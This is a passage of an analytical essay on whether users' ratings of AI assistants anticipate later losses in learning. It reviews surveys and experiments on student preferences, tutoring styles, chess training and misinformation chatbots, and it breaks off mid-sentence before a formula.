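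People may not divide neatly into those who delegate and those who learn. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter of them, 74 people, agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. These people agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to make life easier. They also agreed more strongly that they used chatbots to improve their abilities, with a median answer of 5 on a five-point scale, compared with 4 for the others.

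The difference could have arisen simply because heavy users have more reasons for everything they do. Still, people who intend to learn can also feel dependent. In written answers, Milton and colleagues' participants described dependence as a combination of constant use, a wish for efficiency and delegation. Some also said their abilities were wasting away. Those who considered themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. Milton and colleagues take this as a sign that the questionnaires, which draw largely on clinical ideas of addiction, miss part of what young adults mean by dependence. The answers don't measure how well participants perform without assistance, so the loss of ability is only their impression.

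### What learners say they want

Several surveys from 2026 suggest that many students want something other than finished answers. Managers seem to want finished answers more often, so a preference model that learns to favor them may suit students less well.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, surveyed 330 pupils in grades 7 to 11 at three public schools in China about AI tutors for maths. Asked what good help looked like when they were stuck, 65.6% chose hints that would let them continue thinking, 17.5% wanted more time, and 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they didn't understand. Only 3.0%, or ten pupils, wanted the correct answer straight away. Asked in an open question to name something an AI tutor should never do, 54.9% wrote giving the answer directly.

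Older pupils in Switzerland expressed similar views at greater length. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, examined 49 essay drafts, written without AI by International Baccalaureate students (median age 17), on whether using AI changes what it means to learn. In 39 drafts, students linked reliance on AI to thinking less. In 26, they described at least one way an AI could support thinking, such as asking critical questions or giving feedback without revealing the solution. One student wanted an AI that would quiz people on the basics of a topic and make them explain their answers.

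In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026) put parallel questions to 90 programming students and 50 educators, most of them in the United States. Among the students, 68% preferred direct help, while 62% of the educators preferred indirect help such as hints. The educators rated requests to generate code as the least valuable for learning and gave some of their highest ratings to requests for examples and for explanations of code.

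Part of the conflict probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. A pupil who writes down what a tutor should never do is proposing a general policy, and she gives up nothing by ruling out direct answers while she fills in a questionnaire. A programming student who thinks about direct help may be remembering being stuck on an error message close to a deadline. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the reflective self fills in the questionnaire, and the impulsive self is more likely to be the one asking for help when work is due.

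The programming survey offers some support for this explanation. When asked what rule a course should have, 55.6% of its students wanted AI use allowed with conditions, and only 20.0% wanted it mostly open. Ma and colleagues interpret this as acceptance that courses need rules to separate support for learning from handing in an AI's answer. Many of the students who wanted direct help for themselves must therefore have wanted limits for the course, or at least not have wanted AI use mostly open. Students who explained why they preferred typing questions freely, without a template, tended to mention speed and being stuck.

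Favero and colleagues found the same tension within individual essays. One student, who could presumably explain why effort matters, admitted feeling no need to think because the AI would do it faster and better. Another wrote that stressed students who see no other option can easily slip into casual AI use.

That explanation is incomplete, though, because Li and colleagues did ask pupils about being stuck. But those pupils were only imagining it, with no work due at the time. The questionnaire also made hints sound attractive by saying they would let the pupil continue thinking, and the alternative it offered was a tutor that simply gives the correct answer. Direct help with a program can reveal less than that, such as which line is faulty. The samples also differ in age, country and subject. In China, teachers passed on the invitations, which may have encouraged pupils to give answers that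 teachers like, even though the survey was anonymous. The Swiss essays also came from schools.

A better test would ask the same students both questions, the general one in advance and the other when they are stuck on a real assignment. Until someone runs that test, the surveys give good reason to think that many learners prefer guidance when they consider the question, but they show little about how often that preference determines what learners ask for.

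The surveys support the defenders of ratings in one respect. The pupils and essay writers already believe that finished answers can stop them learning, so they have at least some of the knowledge they would need to rate with later value in mind. They can also ask an ordinary assistant for hints today. But critics can cite the same surveys and argue that developers mostly collect users' judgments of individual responses, not their views on how assistants should tutor. If a student criticizes finished answers in an essay but gives them a thumbs up, training will use only the thumbs up.

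Graduated help might satisfy both a pupil's wish to finish a task and their wish to learn from it. Li and colleagues asked pupils what an AI tutor should do if it could detect that they were stuck, and 52.4% wanted small hints first and stronger help later, while 24.2% wanted help only on request. To time its hints well, a tutor would need to follow the pupil's work. About three-quarters of the pupils would share their problem-solving steps for this purpose, but only 34.8% would share whether they were paying attention.

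Ma and colleagues note that students who find indirect help too slow may give up on a teaching tool and go back to one that gives complete answers. They also warn that students who control the level of help may raise it until they get something close to the answer.

### Tasks that are hard to sort

The manager and the student are easy cases because we know which of them has an exam. Many people hand over a task today without knowing whether they will need the skill later. In the earlier example, the answer-giving assistant was worth 3 points more now, and losing the skill was worth 7.2 points in today's terms. That assumed the user would certainly need it. If she needs it only with probability π, her expected loss is 7.2π, and she is right to delegate as long as

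7.2π < 3, or π < 0.42

A trainee who will probably become an analyst should not delegate writing formulas, but a manager with a one-in-ten chance of moving to a job that requires them can reasonably do so.

How quickly she could relearn the skill also matters. If relearning it would take 2 points of effort, and she would have time to do so before she needed it, she can't lose more than 2 points, so she can delegate even if she is sure to need the skill. This applies fairly well to a particular spreadsheet formula, which anyone who understands spreadsheets can look up, but not to understanding spreadsheets, or to reading and arithmetic, which take years to learn and which so much else depends on.

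Checking an assistant's work is a separate skill from doing the work, and people may need it even for tasks they are happy to hand over. A navigator using GPS will notice if he arrives at the wrong harbour, but a wrong sales total looks just like a right one. The manager caught her error only because she had invoices to compare the total with, which didn't require knowing how to write the formula. Without invoices, she would have had to read the formula and see that it skipped a row. By Sharma and colleagues' test, losing the ability to check the total would count as disempowering, since her beliefs about her own sales would be only as accurate as the assistant.

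This suggests dividing a task into parts before deciding whether to delegate it. The manager could give up writing formulas but keep the ability to test them on a few rows where she knows the answer. Some educators in Ma and colleagues' survey wanted a similar arrangement for students, who could use code from an AI if they could explain it. These surveys don't establish how well people can learn to check a kind of work they have never done. If people need a lot of practice writing formulas before they can spot a bad one, far fewer tasks are safe to hand over completely than the delegation argument implies.

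Beginners are the hardest case for reflective endorsement. A first-year accounting student can't tell which parts of the course she will rely on in her third year, however carefully she thinks about it. Asking her afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, because she could sincerely endorse either outcome. She may learn to write formulas, become an analyst and be glad she learned, or she may never learn, take a job that doesn't require them and be content. The standard is decisive only when she would reach the same judgment in both cases, as she surely would about being able to read.

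Ratings inherit her uncertainty, and averaging them is unlikely to remove it, because other beginners share her ignorance.

People usually deal with this by trusting someone who has already been through it, such as a teacher or whoever designed the course. That is also delegation, a kind most students would endorse. Developers have begun to treat younger users differently. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. But adults can be beginners too. More than half of the students in the programming survey had six months' experience or less, and almost all of them were undergraduates or graduate students.

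A developer could let adult beginners choose between an explanation and a finished answer, and still change the default for those who don't choose. OpenAI uses code as an example of why defaults are needed, because a request with no further context could call for a detailed explanation or just for code that runs. Users can override either default. An assistant might explain a formula when a message mentions a course and omit the explanation when it mentions a sales report. If it guesses wrong, a manager who gets an unneeded explanation loses a few seconds, while a student who gets only the formula may not realise she has missed anything.

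Stronger protection would have to stay in place even when a beginner asks for the answer, as it does with the ninth-grade tutor. OpenAI gives developers wide freedom to set such restrictions, trusting that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive in an open market. Competition is reasonable protection for a manager whose assistant won't stop teaching. But where students choose the tool themselves, it could also drive out a tutor whose restrictions were good for them.

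## Short experiments on whether ratings anticipate later benefit

Students could protect a demanding tutor from that kind of competition by rating it highly, but they would have to recognise, while it was making them work, that it was also teaching them more. Defenders who say raters anticipate later value think people can do this, and a researcher can test the claim in a single session.

In these experiments, a researcher randomly assigns people to one of two kinds of help, such as finished formulas or hints, and asks them to rate the help or say how much they learned. She then takes the help away, gives everyone the same test, and checks whether the kind of help with higher ratings also led to higher scores.

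Few experiments with AI assistants take all of these steps. Several compare test scores but not ratings, so they show a loss without showing whether users expected it. Others let people choose how to use the assistant, which makes it hard to tell whether different results come from how people used it or from differences between the people themselves.

The experiments also have to compare kinds of help, because a correlation across individuals can mislead. In an invented example, three students who receive finished formulas rate the session 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 and then score 40, 50 and 60 on the test. Three others, who receive hints, give ratings of 4, 5 and 6 and score 50, 60 and 70. Within each group, students who gave higher ratings also scored higher, and across all six there is a slight positive correlation of about 0.13. But the formulas have an average rating of 7 and an average test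 score of 50, while the hints average 5 and 60. The students have a fair idea of how they compare with others who had the same help, but they can't see how the kind of help affected their own scores, so a preference model trained on their ratings would learn to favour the formulas.

### Felt and measured learning in physics classes

The clearest experiment of this kind did not involve AI. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared active instruction with lectures in large introductory college physics courses. Active instruction followed research on good teaching practice and had students work during class, while an experienced and highly rated instructor gave the lectures. The researchers randomly assigned students to the two methods and gave both groups the same content and handouts. The instructor did not try to persuade anyone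 that either method was better.

Students in the active classes learned more than students in the lectures but felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues think students noticed the extra effort and took it as a sign that they were learning badly. The researchers warn that a star lecturer could create such a strong feeling of learning that students would choose lectures over active classes.

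If the effort of learning itself causes the errors in ratings, most learners will err in the same direction, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out. For the same reason, students might rate an assistant that explains a formula fluently above one that asks them to try first.

Deslauriers and colleagues add that students can discover the value of active work on their own over a semester, although they may learn less in the meantime. This supports the defenders' argument about repeat users more than their argument about foresight. It suggests that ratings from the first few sessions are the least reliable, yet an assistant may collect a rating after a single answer.

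Evidence from other classrooms is mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This fits the physics result, but it is only an association, and students' feelings alone can't show whether they misjudged how much they had learned.

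Medical students reacted the other way in a randomised crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*. They rated the active sessions higher for enjoyment, perceived learning and the instructor, and were keener to have all their courses taught that way. They already had a degree and a year of medical school, and the paper suggests that advanced students may be better judges of their own learning, or that the subject matter could explain the difference. If experience is the reason, a beginner in accounting, who has the most to learn, would give less reliable ratings than a third-year student.

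### Losses that users may not have noticed

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this experiment, with about 1,000 students over one semester, unrestricted access raised practice performance by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without GPT-4, by 17%. A version that gave teacher-designed hints avoided much of the loss.

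*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students with unrestricted access did not recognise that their performance had declined. This is direct evidence against the idea that ratings anticipate later benefit. The students' mistake is easy to understand, because the practice sessions gave them good reason to think they were doing well. In the earlier calculation, a user's rating reflected a share *s* of the skill she would lose. If she notices none of the loss, *s* is zero, and her rating will be the same whether she stands to lose one mark or thirty.

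The experiments by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 people in all, also show worse performance after AI help is removed, but they are a weaker test of whether users foresee this. In the first, Americans recruited online solved twelve fraction problems, either with GPT-5 in a sidebar or without help. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so users could get the solution by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the other group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

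Some of that gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, which weak participants could do with the assistant but not alone. In a second experiment, they based exclusions on a test of ability that everyone took before the help began. The gap narrowed from seventeen points to six (71% against 77%), which is a more believable estimate of the loss. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

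It isn't clear that these participants should have anticipated anything. There was no penalty for wrong answers, and although they had been told they would have the assistant for some of the problems, they didn't know when it would be removed. Unless they cared about fractions, they were delegating a task, and it would have been sensible to rate instant answers highly. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the groups, although they had done about equally well on the first test.

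Software developers have more reason to care about learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the developers with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and did not finish significantly faster. Those who had delegated the work to the AI scored lowest, though that comparison was not randomised. Anyone who notices that help neither saves time nor teaches should rate it poorly, but the test scores can't show whether these developers noticed.

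### Two tutors compared on ratings and learning

Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement*, collected both measures. They randomly assigned students on a graduate robotics course in Switzerland to one of two AI tutors for three lab sessions in a six-week programme. The Socratic tutor answered questions with further questions instead of giving solutions. The prompt-refining tutor checked whether a request was clear and showed some of the student's reasoning. If it fell short, the tutor suggested two better versions and answered once the student chose one or wrote an acceptable one.

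In each session, students took a test, programmed with the tutor for 75 minutes, and took another test. Students with the Socratic tutor did markedly worse on the programming in the first session, but that difference then disappeared. In the third session, their test results improved by 0.72 standard deviations more than the other group's.

The figure of 0.72 overstates their advantage. The Socratic group started that session 0.52 standard deviations behind, so it finished only about 0.2 ahead. A group that happens to do badly on one test tends to move back toward the average on the next, whatever tutor it has. Brender and colleagues found no difference in learning in the first two sessions, and only 66 of the 172 students on the course took part in the third.

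The students nevertheless rated the prompt-refining tutor half a standard deviation higher for helping them learn. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random student with the prompt-refining tutor would give a higher rating than a random student with the Socratic one about 64 times in 100. The students also thought the prompt-refining tutor was better at teaching them to write useful prompts. Brender and colleagues suggest that ease of use explains the preference. In the third session, students copied and pasted 17 of the 35 improved prompts they took from the tutor.

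The difference in final test scores was small, so this reversal is less clear than the one in the physics classes. But the ratings showed no advantage for the Socratic tutor and, if anything, were lower for it.

Part of the advantage may also have appeared only later. After the labs, 52 students used an ordinary chatbot, with no tutoring rules, for a three-week group project. Brender and colleagues classified 17 of them as mostly asking questions to improve their understanding, and 13 of those 17 had previously used the Socratic tutor. Groups with more students who asked this kind of question did better in an oral exam on the theory behind their project than groups with more students who mainly asked for help with errors. To capture the tutor's full value, a rating would have had to include its effect on how students later used the ordinary chatbot.

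No student tried both tutors, so each could compare hers only with what she expected from a tutor. A judge in approval-based training, by contrast, often sees two responses side by side. That would make it obvious which response demands more work, but not which one leads to the better test score.

### Doing well with help

People who can't observe their own learning may judge it by how well they do with the assistant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of how badly this can work. Participants played puzzles from the end of a game of Othello, in which the player with more of the 64 discs on the board wins. For the first puzzle, 111 people had an AI coach and 100 did not. The researchers gave the coach the best next move, which it would reveal to anyone who asked. Everyone then played two similar puzzles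 alone.

The coach raised the average score from about 21.5 discs to 27.3 while people had it. In the later puzzles the two groups performed about equally well. But among the people who had the coach, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31. This seems to be partly because of how they used it. People who often asked for the next move won more discs in the first puzzle and fewer in the later ones. Those who often explained their own thinking did no better than others in the first puzzle but did better in the later ones. Li, Bianchi and colleagues didn't assign these habits, so people who explained their thinking may have done better later because they also tend to study the board.

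If users rate an assistant by how well they do with it, their ratings will tend to favour the habits that went with worse play without it. Two players whom the researchers chose as extreme cases show how this might happen. One asked "where?!", then "now?" four times, and finished the conversation in 68 seconds. This player narrowly won the first puzzle, strongly agreed that the coach was easy to use, and then did badly without help. The other asked about general principles, never asked for a move, and lost the first puzzle heavily, but then tied for the best score without help. That player still called the coach "not helpful" because it kept suggesting things to think about.

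Both players judged themselves more accurately after playing alone. On a seven-point scale of how successful they felt, the first went from 6 to 1 and the second from 2 to 5. Across all the players who had used the coach, felt success after the later puzzles correlated with actual success at 0.41. They gave these ratings after the unaided games, so the correlation shows hindsight rather than anticipation. It was almost the same, 0.43, for people who had never had the coach.

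Even in hindsight, the coached players overestimated how much the coach had helped them. They felt more successful in the later puzzles than the other players did, with an average rating of 2.95 against 2.51, although they hadn't played significantly better. Like the six students in the invented example, they had some idea of how they compared with one another but overestimated how well the whole group had done.

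Assisted scores can also mislead an outside observer. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people arrange six objects in order from a set of logical clues. Everyone first worked alone, then had a 20-minute period in which some could give up a few points to have a simulated AI place one object, and then worked alone again. Wu and colleagues predicted each person's performance in the last period from their speed and accuracy in the middle one. For people who had used the AI, the prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects a minute, or about 6% of their actual rate. For those who hadn't, it was slightly too low.

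People decided for themselves whether to ask for help, so weaker solvers may have asked more. Wu and colleagues, however, assigned the price of help at random. People who could get help at a low price improved less than people with no AI, but the evidence for this was weak, and all the groups were about equally accurate at the end. The safest conclusion is that people can learn less about their skill from succeeding with help than they might assume, though how much less will vary with the task.

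Rismanchian and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that involve working on a graph, which are much harder to give to one. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Also relative to graph problems, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% on supervised placement tests but rose by 85% on unsupervised tests.

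For a student who used to have a 60% chance of getting a word problem right, these changes would mean about 53% with a supervisor present and 74% without one. A university that saw only the unsupervised results would think its students were improving. Rismanchian and colleagues inferred AI use from the type of problem without observing it directly, and their estimate of the supervised decline is imprecise, plausibly anywhere from 2% to 44%. Still, it is hard to think of another cause that would lower supervised results while raising unsupervised ones.

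### Experiments with better results

AI assistance sometimes improves learning, and users who approve of it are sometimes right. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test taken immediately afterwards without any resources, students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations) than the others. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead.

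Each test in the first session had only five questions, so the immediate gain was a third of a question. But the gain was in unassisted performance, in proctored sessions, and it came from an ordinary chatbot. The students also wrote a second essay a week later without AI, and those who had been allowed to use AI for the first essay wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question.

How the students used AI probably explains much of the difference from the fraction experiments. More than half of the students with access asked AI to explain concepts, while fewer than a third asked it to draft text. Those with access spent less time writing than the other students and more time reading and searching. They also knew that their performance would affect their pay and they had to demonstrate what they understood. Students who mainly had AI do the work wrote better essays in the first session,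 but the improvement was gone a week later.

Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them. Students who had been allowed to use AI gave estimates that were, on average, close to the measured effect, while the others overestimated it. The groups of students that gained most also believed they had gained most. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people can judge how an assistant affects their learning, at least after they have used one.

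This experiment is less informative about whether people consider later benefit when they rate. Students with access to AI reported enjoying the task 13% more, so a student who cared only about enjoying the session would also have approved of AI. When the more pleasant option is also more instructive, people can rate it correctly without thinking ahead. An experiment can test whether they think ahead only if the two conflict, as they did in the physics classes. The question about test scores also directed students' attention to learning, which a thumbs-up button doesn't.

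Maier and colleagues tested whether feedback could help people manage this conflict. In August 2026, 704 adults in the UK practised fractions with an assistant and then took a six-problem test without it. Unlike Liu and colleagues' participants, they knew that the test would measure what they could do without help. Their assistant also offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only if explicitly asked. Fewer than 40% of the people who had the plain version ever asked for a complete answer.

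People with the plain assistant solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out a six-point loss like the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, so although it shows that harm isn't inevitable, this assistant may still have done some harm.

Other participants received a short message after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. Their odds of asking for a complete answer were about half those of people who didn't get the messages, and their odds of solving each test problem were about 50% higher. Both results were statistically significant on the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned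 in advance, but would narrowly miss significance on a conventional two-sided test. People who got the messages did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so the messages seem to have prevented a loss rather than produced a gain.

An incentive to avoid asking for full solutions worked less well. Some participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for general guidance at most, but only 1 point if they had asked for the whole solution. They consulted the assistant less overall but showed no sign of learning more. The points gave them a reason to avoid help but no information about which kinds of help were useful.

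The feedback messages changed what participants did, but those who received them were not detectably better than the others at predicting, before the test, how many problems they would solve. Such messages might therefore fail to improve ratings too. A student reminded to practise might ask for fewer finished answers and still give a thumbs up to each one she got. Maier and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the assistant, so the effect on ratings is unknown.

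### Rating an answer after seeing its consequences

Another approach is to collect ratings after the consequences are visible. Waiting for them would often take too long, and by then a student may have forgotten the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, therefore simulates the consequences. An evaluator sees an assistant's advice, then a simulated account of what happened to someone who followed it, and only then gives a rating. The assistant is trained on these ratings as it would be on any others.

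Liang and colleagues tested this in experiments with people and on three tasks in which an assistant acts as a consultant. Assistants trained on the hindsight ratings left users significantly better off than those trained on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction remained high.

The comparison indirectly measures what immediate ratings leave out. If evaluators already anticipated the consequences of advice, showing them those consequences would change little. The improvement means that, for these tasks, the immediate ratings did not reflect something that mattered to users. The high satisfaction suggests that developers could correct this omission without making an assistant that people dislike.

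Dependence is harder to simulate than the result of bad advice. For the accounting student, a simulation would have to predict how well she does on the exam three weeks after receiving the finished formula. That depends on how much a finished formula reduces learning, and the experiments gave conflicting results on this. Training on a simulation with no learning loss would lead the assistant to keep handing over formulas, while training on one with a large loss would lead it to withhold them from people who could use them safely. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated long-term effects.

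One advantage of simulation over real experience is that it could show an evaluator how the same student would do on an exam after getting finished formulas and after getting explanations, while a real student takes the exam only once. Experiments such as those on fractions and robotics could supply the numbers, with separate estimates for people who ask for answers and people who ask for hints.

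### How far ratings look ahead

These experiments can only indicate whether people gave later benefits enough weight to rate the better help higher, not how much weight they gave them. Measuring that would require knowing what the immediate convenience and the later skill were each worth to the same person. In the physics classes, the weight was too low, and the robotics students' ratings also tended to favor the worse help. The students who used AI to study gene editing and similar topics judged its effect well, but they did not have to choose between an easy session and a useful one.

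This pattern suggests that ratings contain information about learning, but mostly about learning that feels good at the time. A clear explanation after half an hour of confusion is pleasant and useful, so people will probably reward it. They are less likely to reward a question that makes them do the next step themselves. Defenders of ratings are therefore right that approval can favour clear explanations over bad teaching. They have much less evidence that it can favour effort over convenience, which is what people who worry about dependence are concerned with.

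This evidence is limited because the students rated a class, a tutor or their own progress after a whole session or course, while developers often ask users to rate a single response, which gives them less to go on. On the other hand, some users are experienced learners like the medical students, and people who choose to study with an assistant may care more about the result than people paid a few dollars to work on fractions.

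Feedback seems most likely to improve ratings when it shows people what they can do alone. The Othello player who had relied on the coach felt successful until the next puzzle, minutes later. General information about AI may help less. The students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment who were not allowed to use AI could explain how it might help or harm learning, but still overestimated its effect on their scores.

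An assistant could use this by asking for a rating later in the conversation. After giving the accounting student a formula for one region, it could invite her to write the formula for another, then ask her to rate the help once she had tried. If she couldn't write it, her rating would reflect at least part of the loss. She still wouldn't know whether an explanation would have helped her more, unless she had received one for a similar problem and could compare the two attempts. The sales manager would find the exercise a nuisance, so the assistant should make it easy to skip. But the students most eager to finish would skip it too, and the developer would lose the ratings that most needed correcting.

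## Experiments over weeks on whether repeat users notice and change course

An accounting student who pastes formulas into an AI assistant every evening for a term has far more chances to discover a problem than someone who spends an hour on fractions. Defenders of user ratings argue that these chances let repeat users correct what first impressions miss. This requires the student to notice that her learning has slowed, realise that the assistant is the reason, and change what she does. These are the first three of the five conditions described earlier, and she can meet one without meeting the next.

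Most experiments end long before users could notice a problem and change course. A few have followed people for three to twelve weeks, and the longest involved chess players.

### Twelve weeks of chess training

For *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave chess club members a custom training app for 12 weeks. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, 216 players with at least a year of training took part, and about half were 18 or younger. Their coaches invited them and reminded them to practise, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that chess suits a long study because tools such as ChatGPT keep changing while researchers try to measure their effects.

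The players practised against a chess engine set to their level. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the app alerted every player when a position offered an especially good move, without showing the move. After the player moved, the app either confirmed that this was the best move or revealed the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. The researchers also gave some players, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it.

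In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis reports that players improved by 64% when the system decided when to help them, but by 30% when they could also ask for help on demand. On-demand help initially raised performance in training games, but the players without it eventually caught up in those games. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the skill gap remained in tests several weeks after the training ended.

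Pressing the button did the most harm in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. It made little difference in positions that were trivial or far too hard, where the player had little to gain from thinking longer. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, but this explains only part of their smaller improvement. If improvement were proportional to games played, 24% fewer games would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, but their actual gain was 30%.

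The players with the button seem to have understood the problem. Many said in surveys after the study that pressing it made them feel they had accomplished less. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Yet their requests rose from about five a game in the first week to eleven in the twelfth. Knowledge at Wharton reports that by then they were asking for the best move every three or four moves.

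This supports the defenders' claim that repeat users notice, since the players identified the button as the cause, rather than a lack of talent or a run of strong opponents. But the study undermines the claim that noticing leads to correction. The players pressed the button more than twice as often, even though they could simply have stopped, without having to find another app, pay more or persuade the provider to change anything.

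How much they had noticed is less certain. The surveys and interviews took place after the training, when players may have seen the problem more clearly than they had in week three. The players with the button also did improve, so they couldn't have seen from their own results that they could have improved by 64%. They may have known that relying on the button was bad for them without knowing that they were losing half their progress. A player who thought she was losing a tenth of it might reasonably have carried on. Poulidis calls the pattern a classic failure of self-regulation, but it could be partly because players didn't know how much progress they were losing.

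### Why knowing was not enough

Advanced players were no better than beginners at resisting the button, and both groups came to rely on it too much. This is evidence against the idea that more skilled people will recognise when help is harming them. More motivated players, as measured by their weekly hours of chess before the study, lost substantially less by having the button, though even the most motivated learned less than similar players without it. Hours of play are only a rough measure of motivation, since they also depend on free time. But if keener learners do lose less, the typical user of a general assistant may do worse than these players, who had all trained at a club for at least a year.

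Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, offer an explanation of how a button that people are free to ignore can harm them. In their model, a junior researcher is tempted by immediate payoffs and has to exert self-control to resist them, so an extra option can make her worse off, which ordinarily isn't possible. AI makes a quick project more likely to succeed but prevents her from learning by doing, so access to it can push her away from a more valuable long-term project. Access can leave her worse off even if she never uses AI. They also find that AI can lead her to acquire more skill in some cases.

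Here is how this might apply to chess, with invented numbers. Suppose working out a move is worth 6 points to a player in the long run, and pressing a button to see the answer is worth 2. If resisting the button takes effort worth 5 points, thinking for herself leaves her with only 1, so she presses it and gets 2. If resisting takes effort worth 3, she thinks for herself and ends up with 3. Without the button, she would have had 6 points in both cases.

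A player in this position would prefer an app without the button. Glessmer reports that when the researchers asked people what kind of training they would choose in future, "no tips" was the most popular answer among players who had the button, though only 40% chose it. She interprets this as a wish to avoid temptation. But that answer also rules out the automatic alerts, so some of these players may have just disliked being interrupted.

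Even so, asking players about future training revealed a preference that nobody could have inferred from how often they pressed the button. If a developer counted each press as approval, players would seem to value the feature more every week. If the developer asked them to choose their settings before a session, some would probably turn the feature off. The pupils who told researchers that a maths tutor should never give direct answers were also choosing in advance. Developers who want evidence of people's long-term interests could collect more of these advance choices and give them more weight than requests made during a task.

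They could also make help slightly harder to get. In the logic-puzzle experiment described earlier, Wu and colleagues found that people asked for help less often when they lost more points for doing so. Knowledge at Wharton suggests a 30-second wait before a hint, or a limit on hints per session. The chess study tested neither, so it is unclear whether players would use the 30 seconds to think or just wait.

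### Feeling taught

Chess players get blunt feedback whenever they lose to another person, but someone learning to recognise false news stories may get none, and may wrongly feel that she is improving.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested 67 American and British adults three times over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot, which looked up evidence and tried to talk them out of any wrong answers. Finally, they judged new items alone.

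Participants' accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot than before they consulted it. On new items they judged alone afterwards, their accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Almost all of the fall came from failing to recognise fake items.

That fall may not mean people had lost a skill. Rani and colleagues regard accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had talked to the chatbot, as a cleaner measure of what people had learned. It was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. People seem to have recovered between sessions, so the larger fall may have come from tiredness or a temporary habit of leaving the checking to the chatbot. The study also had no group without AI, so the researchers can't tell how much accuracy would have changed anyway.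 The safest conclusion is that three sessions with the chatbot did not make people detectably better at spotting fakes on their own.

Eighteen participants (27%) began as sceptics and said by the end that the chatbot had taught them something. One complained in the first session that it cited no sources, and four weeks later credited it with teaching them to check a story against several others. Rani and colleagues describe this group as reporting better detection while their performance declined, but they measured the decline across all 67 participants and do not report a separate figure for these eighteen. Someone who learned to compare sources may also have gained a useful habit that a test based on a headline and a picture would not detect.

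If the eighteen were mistaken, repeated use had made their judgment worse. Their initial doubt was reasonable, but they became more confident with experience. A provider that surveyed them after four weeks would have received better reviews than after the first session, without any improvement in their unassisted performance.

Another eight people (12%) became more sceptical. One of them wrote of being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. Rani and colleagues also quote this remark as an example from the fourteen people they describe as growing dependent. The two groups evidently overlap, which makes the percentages less reliable. But the remark fits both descriptions, as the chess players' comments do, because a person can notice that she has stopped thinking and still not start again.

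### How many problems it takes to notice

In each session of the misinformation study, a participant's results came from only four new items, which they judged alone. A person's score could therefore change only in steps of 25 points, so nobody could have seen a 15-point fall in their own results. The researchers detected the fall by combining the judgments of 67 people.

The number of problems a user would need depends on the size of the loss. Suppose she solves a share *p* of problems alone after practising without an assistant, and a smaller share *q* after practising with one. Researchers commonly plan a study to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of test problems they need in each condition is then roughly

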